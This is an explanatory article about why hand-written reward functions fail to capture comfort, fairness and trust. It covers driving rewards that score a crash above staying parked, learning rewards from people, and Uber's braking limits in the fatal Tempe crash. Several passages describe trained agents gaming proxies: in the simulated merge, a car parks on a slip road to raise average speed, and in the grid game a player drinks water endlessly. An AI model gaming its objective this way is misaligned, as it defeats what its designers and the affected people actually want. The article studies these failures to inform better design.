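# Why hand-specified rewards fail for comfort, fairness and trust in deployed systems

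## What a reward function is and how a human quality becomes a number in it

A reward function is a formula that assigns a number to what a machine does. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives the number, and over many attempts shifts towards the behaviour that brings the largest total. Similar formulas help steer self-driving cars and order the posts in a social media feed. Some inputs, such as distance, time and fuel, are easy to measure. But engineers also want machines to be comfortable to ride in, fair or trustworthy, and they often add such a quality to the formula as another quantity multiplied by a number. The results have often been poor, partly because of the arithmetic involved.

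### The weighted sum and its exchange rates

Reward functions that people write by hand commonly take this form:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f is a reward term, which measures one thing, such as progress along a route or hard braking. Each w is a weight, the number that multiplies the term. The score for a trip is the sum of R over every step. Engineers who plan robots' paths tend to write a cost function and minimise it instead. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compares the terms used in several fields and equates a cost with a reward multiplied by minus one.

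The terms come in different units, and the weights convert them to a common one. Suppose a hospital delivery robot earns one point for every second by which it beats a two-minute deadline and loses w points for every second it spends within a metre of a person. The route through the lobby takes 60 seconds, 10 of them close to people. The back corridor takes 90 seconds and is empty. So the lobby scores 60 − 10w and the corridor scores 30.

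| Fine per close second (w) | Lobby | Corridor | Route the robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 30 | lobby |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | either |
| 4 | 20 | 30 | corridor |

Only one weight differs between the top and bottom rows, and changing it changes the robot's route. The ratio of the two weights determines how the robot trades delay against time beside a person. At w = 4, one second beside a person lowers the score as much as four seconds of delay. Doubling both weights would double every score but leave every choice the same, which is why *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) treats only the proportions between weights as meaningful.

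Designers rarely have a principled way to set these rates when one term is measured in seconds and another in fines or collisions. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, and some outcomes already have a price. The US Department of Transportation valued a "statistical life" at $11.6 million in 2020, which makes cutting one person's risk of death by one in a million worth $11.60. It is much harder to find a price for startling a patient in a lobby.

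### Qualities that no sensor reads

Shi and Knox advise designers to ask why each objective matters. For "drive smoothly", the final answer is to spare passengers discomfort. Discomfort is, in their words, "typically not directly measurable", so the designer has to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality. A natural candidate for comfort is jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which a passenger feels as a jolt.

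Comfort, unlike fuel use, is a judgement by the person inside the car, who can be uncomfortable even when the driving is safe. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driver who brakes later than the passenger would like. The stop is safe, but the passenger is briefly frightened, not knowing whether the driver has noticed the need to slow down. They call passenger experience "an underdefined concept" but insist that it belongs in the reward function.

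People do recognise these qualities when they meet them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensors, and it is unclear how to write one, though a person can judge the result. Context also matters, since half a metre between a robot and a person is normal in a lift but alarming in an empty hall. People differ too. Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers, regulators and nearby residents among those with a stake in how a car drives. They expect values and driving culture to vary by region, so the ideal might be several reward functions rather than one.

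Fairness depends on what each person gets relative to others, and people who agree on every figure can still disagree about whether the split is fair. Trust depends on what the machine did last time. It can also be misplaced, so more trust is not always better.

### Gaming, odd trade-offs and misweighting

The hospital robot's penalty grows with each second it spends near people, so passing them at double speed halves the penalty but frightens them more. This is called gaming, or reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without improving the quality it stands for, or even while making that quality worse. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes gaming a flawed score from exploiting bugs and omissions in the training environment, because engineers fix the first by changing the reward and the second by changing the environment. The boundary between the two is fuzzy, as the paper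 acknowledges.

Suppose the robot is carrying an urgent blood sample with w set at 4. It detours through the corridor to avoid disturbing visitors who would gladly have stepped aside, and arrives 30 seconds later. This is an odd trade-off, a choice that is correct by the formula but that the people affected would reject. It differs from gaming the reward, because the robot did keep its distance. Published driving rewards that score a crash higher than staying parked are a more serious example of an odd trade-off.

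Misweighting means measuring the right things but giving them the wrong relative importance. If patients mind a second of closeness as much as eight seconds of delay, a designer who sets w = 2 has misweighted the formula. The mistake usually becomes apparent when the system makes an odd trade-off.

A reward function can have a wrong term or a wrong weight, and a missing term counts as a wrong one. Knox and colleagues warn that if a car's formula rewards progress but leaves out passenger experience, the car may accelerate and jerk hard. A designer can correct a wrong weight by changing a number, but no choice of weights will fix a formula that measures the wrong thing.

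Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, compared such errors in simulation. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four tasks, trained programs of increasing size on them, and scored the results by the reward they had intended. In one task, a program controlled a car joining a motorway. The aim was to keep journey times short, but the faulty reward used average speed. Small programs merged the car into the traffic, which slowed it a little. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road so that the many cars on the main road never had to brake. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car made no progress.

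By the paper's count, the intended reward fell in five of the nine cases. These were only one of the four rewards with a wrong weight, three of the four that used a wrong measure, and the single reward that measured the right thing in too small an area. Nine hand-picked cases cannot establish a rate, and one of the wrong weights that seemed harmless did harm when training ran longer. Still, the pattern suggests checking what the terms measure before adjusting their weights.

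### Goodhart's law

The general principle is older than machine learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this wording and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

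A proxy can fail to serve its goal in several ways. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the mildest with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height and skill are imperfectly correlated, so the tallest players are not the best ones. A more severe failure occurs when optimisation pushes into extreme cases where the correlation no longer holds. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes two more. In one, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so changing the proxy does not affect the goal. In the other, people deliberately game the proxy.

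In reinforcement learning, the typical curve shows the true reward rising and then falling as an agent optimizes a proxy for it. Similarly, students who start to care about an exam first learn more, but under enough pressure some of them cheat. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this curve in small artificial worlds such as grids and branching trees, using proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. They found a drop in the true reward in 19.3% of experiments and describe the effect as common but not universal.

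Majka and El-Mhamdi help to explain why pushing a proxy higher sometimes serves the goal and sometimes harms it. They write the proxy as the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ, and ask what happens to G among cases with a very high M. If the goal and error are independent and follow bell curves, with variance 4 for the goal and 1 for the error, then cases above some high threshold m have an average goal of about 0.8m, so raising the proxy keeps raising the goal. They also construct a case in which the error is occasionally enormous, usually when the goal is low. There the goal falls towards its minimum as the proxy rises. Whether a comfort proxy is safe to push therefore depends heavily on the rare trips where it differs sharply from actual comfort, and a test on ordinary trips will contain few of them.

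### Learning the reward from people

A designer who cannot specify the right weights can try to infer them from demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, engineers record people doing the task and look for a reward function that the recorded behaviour would maximise. For a weighted sum, *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) states that the weights are acceptable if a program that maximises the sum accumulates, on average, the same amount of each term as the people did, for instance as much hard braking.

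Driving was an early application of apprenticeship learning. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that it is hard to write down exactly how a driver trades one aim against another. *Apprenticeship Learning for Motion Planning with Application to Parking Lot Navigation* reports that demonstrating a few good paths is often much easier than balancing the terms of a cost function by hand, and applies the idea to a robotic car in a car park.

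Many reward functions explain the same driving, and a function that gives zero to everything explains any driving at all. Each algorithm that uses this method therefore needs a further rule for choosing among them. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) works through three such algorithms. Abbeel and Ng accept the ambiguity. Their program may never recover the expert's reward, but it performs nearly as well as the expert when measured by that reward.

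Demonstrations are no use where people can judge a behaviour but cannot perform it. Preference learning asks them to compare instead. A person sees two behaviours, A and B, and picks one, and the program fits a reward function to the picks using the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points predicts each player's chance of winning.

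Fitting runs the calculation backwards. Imagine that 73% of a hospital panel prefer the corridor trip to the lobby trip, and that 73% also prefer a trip 50 seconds shorter than another that is equally close to people. Each result implies a lead of one point. The comparison of trip lengths makes a second of travel worth 1/50, or 0.02 points. The corridor loses 0.6 points for its extra 30 seconds and still leads by one, so the lobby's ten close seconds must cost 1.6 points, or 0.16 each. The panel's exchange rate is eight seconds of delay for each second of closeness. (The absolute size of the weights matters here too, as it does not for a robot choosing a route, because it expresses how consistently people choose.)

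Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to compare clips, one to two seconds long, from simulated robots and Atari games. A typical answer took three to five seconds, and each task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Shi and Knox aim to ask fewer questions by choosing each one to cut the remaining range of possible weights roughly in half. For example, if a person picks the corridor over the lobby, that shows only that their weight w is above 3, so the next question should test a higher value.

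Ratings and surveys are the simplest way to get a number for a quality like comfort. Passengers score the ride, a program learns to predict the score from things it can measure, and the prediction becomes a reward term. Christiano and colleagues found that in some tasks people could give comparisons more easily than numerical scores. Knox and colleagues write that survey answers are biased and that asking after every trip may annoy passengers; whether a passenger books the service again might be more informative.

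Many of these methods fit only the weights. The designer still chooses the terms, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that such lists inevitably omit things the expert cared about. If the designer leaves out jerk, no amount of recorded driving will add it. Christiano and colleagues avoid the list by fitting a neural network to the comparisons, though learned rewards fail in other ways.

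### The same formula under other names

A social media feed ranks posts by a score, which is a weighted sum. Twitter, now X, published its formula in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explained that software predicts the probability that a given reader will like, retweet or reply to a post, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reported one interpretation of the weights, in which a like is worth half a retweet and a reply is worth 27. X still describes its score as a weighted combination of predictions.

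Such weights apply to the probability of an action, not to completed actions. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of X's newer code, puts the weights at 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. If a reader has a 20% chance of liking a post and a 1% chance of replying, the like adds 0.10 to the score and the reply adds 0.05, even though a reply has ten times the weight.

A compliance target also works as an objective, and it can be gamed like any other proxy. If a regulator requires the gap between two groups to stay below some figure, and a company trains its system to meet that requirement, the target acts like a penalty term with a very large weight above the figure and none below it.

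The evidence about these formulas comes from products in daily use, road tests, laboratory studies and simulations, and each kind supports different conclusions. The car that stood still on a slip road in Pan and colleagues' study was simulated. That result shows that a sensible-looking formula can give its highest score to a bad outcome, but not how often engineers would miss the fault before such a car reached a road.

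## Driving research: reward functions that prefer a crash to staying parked

Researchers who train simulated cars usually publish their reward functions, so others can check them with arithmetic. Knox and colleagues checked those from 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten closely and wrote to the authors for details missing from the papers. These were research systems, not products. Five of the ten systems were trained in CARLA, an open driving simulator, and one in a racing video game.

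The review proposes eight "sanity checks" for a reward function. Several need no training run. The checker takes trips whose ranking nobody would dispute and works out whether the formula ranks them the same way.

### A crash against a parked car

One check compares a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would rather the car stayed parked. One of the ten papers used a task in which collisions were impossible, so the check could be applied to only nine reward functions. Seven of them gave the crash the higher score.

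The reward published with CARLA was one of the seven. It gives one point for each metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It deducts two points for swerving fully into another lane and 0.00002 points for total collision damage. Knox and colleagues estimate that on a 1 km route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes halfway scores 501: 500 for distance and 3 for speed, less 2 for leaving its lane. The deduction for damage is too small to show in this total, which is higher than the 0 a parked car scores.

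Another of the seven failed because it penalized standing still too heavily. The car lost points for driving below its desired speed, and the reviewers estimated that six minutes without moving came to −3,711 points. The penalty for a collision was 50 points, and the trip that ended in one still scored about 175. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) describe the same problem in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. A car stuck behind an obstacle may score better by hitting it than by waiting, because the penalty for waiting keeps growing.

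The estimates depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, though the reviewers expect other reasonable assumptions to give the same pattern. The estimates also leave out discounting (giving later rewards less weight), which nearly all the papers used in training.

### How many crashes a formula allows

A reward function can rank parking above a certain crash and still favour driving that ends in a crash absurdly often. To find out how often, Knox and colleagues compare parking, whose result is certain, with a gamble. The car sets out and completes its trip with probability p, or crashes halfway with probability 1 − p. At some value of p the two options have the same expected score:

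G(idle) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

Here G is the total score of a trip. Solving for p gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

This value of p is the indifference point, above which the formula scores driving higher than parking. The reviewers then convert p into a distance. The car completes p/(1 − p) full trips for each crash, and the crashed trip adds another half, so the distance per crash is (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) times the length of a trip.

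Suppose, with invented numbers, that every trip is 10 km long. Completing the trip scores 100, getting halfway scores 50 and staying parked scores 0. With a crash penalty of c points, a trip that ends in a crash halfway scores 50 − c.

| Crash penalty | Score of crashed trip | Indifference point | Distance per crash at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | none | a crash always beats parking |
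| 150 | −100 | 0.5 | 15 km |
| 20,000 | −19,950 | 0.995 | 2,000 km |
| 1,000,000 | −999,950 | 0.9999 | 100,000 km |

With a penalty of 150, p is 100/200, or one half. The car completes one 10 km trip for every crash and drives another 5 km before crashing, so it covers 15 km per crash. In this example, the distance per crash in kilometres is a tenth of the penalty once the penalty exceeds 50. A designer who wants no more than one crash per 100,000 km therefore has to set a penalty of a million beside a reward of 100. Few people would guess that figure, and a penalty of 150 looks strict to someone who hasn't done the calculation.

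Two published reward functions did rank parking above the crash. One, from a study of cars crossing road junctions, gave 1 point for getting across and deducted 10 for a collision and a little for each moment that passed. The reviewers put success at 0.8, waiting at −1 and a crash at −10.1, so the break-even probability of success, p, is 9.1/10.9, or about 0.83. The crossing was about 20 metres long, so driving scores higher than parking even for a car that crashes every 110 metres. The other function, from a system for driving through crowds, breaks even at about one crash per kilometre.

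For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel between police-reported crashes. They took 16- and 17-year-olds, the age group that crashes most, and multiplied their risk by 37 to allow for drunkenness. By this estimate, a drunk teenager crashes roughly once every 2,000 km. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would prefer driving to staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. The multiplier is rough, and Knox and colleagues say that the racing game shouldn't be judged by real-world standards. But even if the human figure were wrong by a factor of 100, the other eight reward functions would still accept more dangerous driving than the drunk teenager's.

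### Why designers keep the penalty small

The main objection to this test is that a large penalty can teach a car never to move. A program that is just starting to learn crashes on most trips. Under the million-point penalty in the illustration, even a program that completed 99 trips in 100 would average about −9,900 points a trip, while a parked car scores 0. The program would therefore score higher by staying parked, but it would then gain no more driving experience and never improve enough to score above 0 by driving.

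Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but regard it as a training difficulty that should not affect how much a crash matters. They suggest starting with a program that already drives fairly well, or with a small penalty that is raised to its true value as the driving improves. They offer no experiment to support this, and the review lists a practical demonstration as future work. Designers of racing programs face a similar trade-off when they set penalties for contact.

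In 13 of the 19 publications, the teams clearly used reward shaping to make learning easier, and in another 2 they arguably did. Reward shaping means adding rewards for behaviour that the designers think will lead to good results. Without it, a car that is rewarded only on arrival may never arrive by chance, and then it has nothing to learn from. The teams rewarded cars for overtaking or keeping their distance, for example, and penalised them for leaving the centre of the lane or for steering at all.

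Each of these habits is sensible but sometimes wrong. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving erratically. In the racing game, cars stuck to the middle of the track because the reward favoured it, and the designers acknowledged that this kept them off the best line. Standard textbooks advise designers to reward the result they want and leave the method to the program. Researchers have also found ways of shaping that provably leave the best behaviour unchanged. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping discussed such a guarantee or separated the added rewards from the real goal.

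### What trial and error does to the weights

Eight of the teams told the reviewers how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car on it and watched the result, then changed the weights or terms and retrained until the car drove acceptably.

Tuning the reward weights by trial and error probably catches the worst failures. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic gaming of the reward in the driving papers and suspect that the designers had already tuned it away. But weights chosen this way may suit only the program the designers were testing, which Knox and colleagues call overfitting. They also suspect that designers train the final system for longer than the trial versions, which would expose it to flaws that the trials were too short to reveal.

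*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea in a small grid game. Food is in one corner and water in another. The player can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to be not hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A reward function for this game is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

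Because the game is small, Booth and colleagues could test 5,196 reward functions with one learning algorithm under different settings. They ranked the reward functions by how long the trained players stayed fed. One setting was the discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count. Changing it from 0.99 to 0.8 produced a ranking almost unrelated to the first, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order.

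They then compared four learning algorithms on 107 reward functions that people had written. Most of the rankings were again unrelated. With one reward function, the agent spent 232,055 of a possible million steps without hunger under one algorithm and 107 under another. The gap remained when they repeated that comparison 30 times.

Thirty researchers and students with experience of reinforcement learning wrote the reward functions. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. Of the 30, 53% submitted a reward function that failed to describe the task, because in at least one layout of the grid the highest-scoring behaviour was not the best way to stay fed. Of the 22 participants Booth and colleagues checked for overfitting, 15 had tried and dropped a reward function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms.

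The most common mistake was to rate each situation by itself. One participant ranked the situations in a seemingly reasonable order, giving 1 point for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. But the player collects points at every step, so its best strategy under these numbers was to stand at the water and drink for the whole game, earning 0.3 each time. Some driving rewards have a similar flaw when a stationary car can keep collecting points.

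The study used one simple game with a known right answer, and seven of the participants were undergraduates, so it cannot show how often driving researchers make the same mistakes. It does suggest that experience offers limited protection against them, since participants had only four numbers to choose. 97% of the participants added shaping even though every available algorithm could learn without it.

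Booth and colleagues see their results as support for an idea in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). A program using this approach treats the written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind, and acts cautiously in unfamiliar ones. A more direct remedy is to check the formula before using it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely a formula's ranking of behaviours matches a person's, though the result can mislead if the person's stated preferences are inaccurate.

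### Putting a price on a passenger's fright

Comfort is harder to put into a formula than a crash, which everyone can recognise, and many designers leave it out. Abouelazm and colleagues found nine publications with no comfort term and no established standard that a designer could copy. The existing industry standard measures vibration reaching the passenger's spine, and its results depend on the passenger's age and height and on the length of the ride.

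Even when designers include a comfort term, it can be crude. The crowd-driving system deducts 0.1 points for any action that speeds up or slows down the car, the same as for a tenth of a second's delay, so a gentle start gets the same penalty as an emergency stop. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that penalties for hard braking can also work against safety.

Better measurements would not fully solve the problem. Late braking frightens passengers before the car begins to slow, so a limit on deceleration or jerk may miss that fear. Passengers could rate the ride afterwards, but their answers would be biased, and there is no obvious way to weigh a rating out of five against minutes or collisions. Knox and colleagues add that a weighted sum may be the wrong form. If a good trip requires both arriving and not crashing, extra points for one should not make up for failing at the other.

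Even progress is hard to reward well. Suppose one taxi service always drops its passengers off halfway, and another cancels half its trips but completes the rest. A term that measures the share of the route covered gives both services the same average score, although the reviewers would much rather use the second.

They propose pricing every term in money. The formula would estimate how a trip changes the net profit of everyone it affects. Each outcome that is not already financial would get a price, perhaps based on what people would pay for it. The designer could then add the terms without weights because they would all share a unit. Suppose passengers would pay 50 cents to avoid a frightening stop and 25 cents to arrive a minute earlier. Under the formula, preventing one frightening stop would justify a delay of up to two minutes.

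Programs for stock trading and tax collection already learn from rewards in money, but Knox and colleagues knew of no driving system that did. Designers who used money would still have to set the prices carefully. A penalty for collisions and a bill for repairs both include damage to the car, so a designer who adds them counts the damage twice. Willingness to pay also depends on income, so the same fright would be priced higher for wealthy passengers. Someone would still have to choose how much each outcome is worth relative to the others, though pricing forces designers to state those choices openly.

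### Strong driving from engineered rewards

Later systems have driven well in simulation without the enormous penalties that the crash test requires. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) share the concerns raised in the review about long sums of shaped terms. They retrained Roach, an earlier system whose reward includes points for matching a target speed. At a red light the target is zero, so a stationary car earns full points for speed. Some cars learned to wait through the green light for the next red one. When the researchers trained the system on larger batches of experience, cars on many routes didn't drive at all.

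CaRL rewards one thing, the percentage of the route that the car completes. At each moment the reward is

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

where RC is the percentage completed in that moment. Each p is a multiplier that equals 1 when the car behaves and falls towards 0 when it speeds or strays from its lane. A collision or a run red light ends the trip, with a final deduction T of 1 point. Since a route contains only 100 points of progress, a car gains nothing by waiting.

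In CARLA, this reward and much longer training produced a driving score of 64 out of 100, compared with 22 for Roach. A handwritten rule-based program scored 73, using extra information about the test situations. CaRL got the location of everything around it directly from the simulator instead of from cameras or other sensors. Jaeger and colleagues leave the move to real cars for future work.

CaRL's reward still ranks a crash above staying parked. A car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49, and a parked car scores 0. The main deterrent to crashing is the loss of the other 50 points. A complete, clean trip therefore scores highest, which is what training needs, and Jaeger and colleagues keep T small to avoid penalising an untrained policy for setting off. But someone deciding whether the trained car is safe enough to drive would need a different formula.

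Comfort is one of the multipliers. CaRL monitors six quantities, including acceleration, jerk and how quickly the car turns. Each one that exceeds its limit lowers the multiplier by a twelfth, so exceeding all six limits halves the reward for progress. The designers set this scale by hand. The multiplier has to stay above zero because a policy early in training cannot avoid driving jerkily and would otherwise earn nothing.

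The limits are loose enough that a car in CARLA can brake at up to 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity, without a comfort penalty. Jaeger and colleagues chose wide limits so that the car could keep to them, and they concede that the ride "might not be comfortable in a real car". In nuPlan, another simulator, which is built from recordings of real traffic, the braking limit is about 4 m/s². That figure comes from recorded human driving, which is less direct evidence than measurements of passengers' own comfort would be.

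The nuPlan benchmark scores cars partly by a weighted average, with weights of 5 for progress, 5 for keeping clear of collisions, 4 for obeying the speed limit and 2 for comfort. Jaeger and colleagues trained another version of CaRL on a reward that was a sum using the same weights, and gave it twice as much experience. In recorded traffic, its comfort score rose from 89 to 97 out of 100 and its overall score from 91.3 to 93.9.

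The same kind of summed reward made driving worse in CARLA, because a stationary car gets the maximum score for comfort, speed and keeping its distance. It worked in nuPlan partly because each clip starts with the car already moving at the human driver's speed, which rules out the easiest bad solution, staying parked from the start.

Jaeger and colleagues describe GIGAFLOW (2025), another system trained in simulation, in which one program controls every vehicle and learns by driving among copies of itself. During training, the system varies the reward weights at random and gives them to the program as input, so it learns many ways of driving. GIGAFLOW's designers still have to choose the weights that produce a good driver, but they can tune them after training instead of guessing them beforehand.

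GIGAFLOW scored 93.8 on nuPlan with traffic that reacts to the car, compared with 93.1 for the tuned CaRL, but it trained on a thousand times as much experience. Such scores are strong evidence of competent driving in simulation but weak evidence of a comfortable ride, because an otherwise perfect car that broke a comfort limit in every clip would still score 87.5.

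## Passenger comfort: braking limits, comfort formulas and driving styles learned from people

A simulated car loses points when it breaks a comfort limit. Engineers can build limits on braking and jerk into a real car's control software, and those limits also apply in an emergency. Uber had done this in the self-driving test car that struck and killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

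### The crash in Tempe

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, published its final report on the crash in 2019. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own driving system and was testing it at night on a public road. One employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched her label between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded the record of where she had been at each switch, so it could not work out that she was moving across the road. Its designers had also made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

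| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Radar detects Herzberg; the software labels her a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | The label changes to bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | The label changes to unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | The label changes to bicycle, fully in the car's path; it is too late to steer around, and a one-second block on braking begins |
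| 0.2 s | 41 mph | The block ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the alert because it was already due to turn right. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber called the one-second block "action suppression". It applied whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. For that second the car held off braking while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over, but the car did not alert her when the second began. If the hazard remained when the second ended, and braking within the car's limits could prevent the crash, the car braked up to those limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though harder braking could have made the impact less severe.

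The jerk limit was the tighter of the two. At 5 m/s³, a car needs 1.4 seconds to build up to braking of 7 m/s², and this one had 1.2 seconds left. By a simple calculation that ignores the delays in real brakes, a car that starts from a steady speed and obeys both limits loses about 8 mph in 1.2 seconds. With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³ and the same deceleration limit, it would lose about 16 mph.

Engineers wrote Uber's rule by hand, but it was not a term in a reward function and had no weights for comparing the harm of a jolt with the harm of hitting someone. A weighted sum would at least have made that comparison, even if the designers had chosen the weights badly.

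Uber told the investigators that it was worried about false alarms, in which the software detects a hazard that isn't there and the car makes a needless extreme manoeuvre. According to an earlier NTSB statement, the company aimed to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The press inferred that passenger comfort was a motive. Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) quoted Timothy Lee of Ars Technica, who explained that more cautious software brakes unnecessarily more often, which makes a ride safer but less comfortable. The inference is reasonable, but needless braking can also be dangerous. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not link those collisions to false alarms.

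The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* identifies the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. She was streaming a television show and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators contributed, as did Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

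The NTSB judged the braking rule less harshly than much of the press did. It accepted that a brief pause might be reasonable in a system still under development, where false alarms are expected, but concluded that refusing to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable had made testing on public roads riskier. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

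After the crash, Uber removed action suppression in stages, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second employee in each car. The company reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, down from up to 45 mph before the crash. When Uber replayed the crash in simulation with newer software, the software recognised a pedestrian crossing the road 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began to brake in time to stop. On that evidence, better recognition would have prevented the crash without any change to the limits, but once recognition had failed, the limits ruled out most of what the car could still do.

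### Testing comfort formulas on people

Engineers who write comfort into a formula usually limit or penalise acceleration and jerk, but they disagree about how much is too much. *Impact analysis of cooperative perception on the performance of automated driving* treats jerk below 1 m/s³ and acceleration below 2 m/s² as signs of comfortable driving. *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Autonomous Driving Based on Cooperative Vehicle Infrastructure System* uses a recommended jerk limit of 2.94 m/s³. Its reward divides jerk and acceleration by different base values, which the designers chose because they gave better control of the car's speed. That is a sensible engineering reason, but little evidence of how passengers weigh jerk against acceleration.

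Some rewards have no threshold. In *Comparative Study of Cooperative Platoon Merging Control Based on Reinforcement Learning*, a group of vehicles learns to merge. One version of the reward is the negative of the group's average jerk, and another uses only the worst jerk in the group. The average can hide one passenger's rough ride among several smooth ones. Using the worst jerk prevents this but doesn't reward smoother rides for the other passengers.

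In *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023) tested how such quantities relate to discomfort. They put 23 people in a driving simulator that physically moves. Each person felt a series of short pushes, with peak accelerations from 0.4 to 2 m/s² and peak jerks from 0.5 to 15 m/s³, and rated the discomfort. The researchers could then compare the ratings with the predictions of existing comfort models.

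Engineers might otherwise use existing models, such as those in ISO 2631, an international standard for vibration and shock. Its vibration model fitted the participants' ratings poorly. Its shock model did reasonably well, as did a model of how intense a motion feels, and both emphasise acceleration. *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* proposes new formulas that combine acceleration, jerk and the direction of the push. A reward that penalises jerk alone therefore leaves out much of what the participants objected to.

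The experiment measured reactions to isolated pushes, without traffic. Its results can help set a limit on motion, but it did not measure the fright that late braking causes.

### The limits in nuPlan and NAVSIM

Benchmarks for driving software apply comfort limits to thousands of scenes. NAVSIM, one of the most widely used, tests the planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path. The planner receives a moment from a recorded drive and proposes a path for the next four seconds. A simulated controller then steers a simplified model of a car along that path while the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements.

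The first version of the NAVSIM score, set out in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), is

score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC falls if the car causes a collision, and DAC is zero if it leaves the drivable area. EP measures progress, and TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time margin from a collision. C, for comfort, is 1 if the motion stays within every limit and 0 otherwise. A plan that is perfect apart from comfort scores 10/12, or 0.83, whether it breaks one limit slightly or all of them badly.

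*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists comfort limits of 4.05 m/s² for braking and 2.40 m/s² for speeding up. Jerk is limited to 4.13 m/s³ along the direction of travel and 8.37 m/s³ in total. There are also limits on sideways acceleration and turning. These are much the same limits as in nuPlan.

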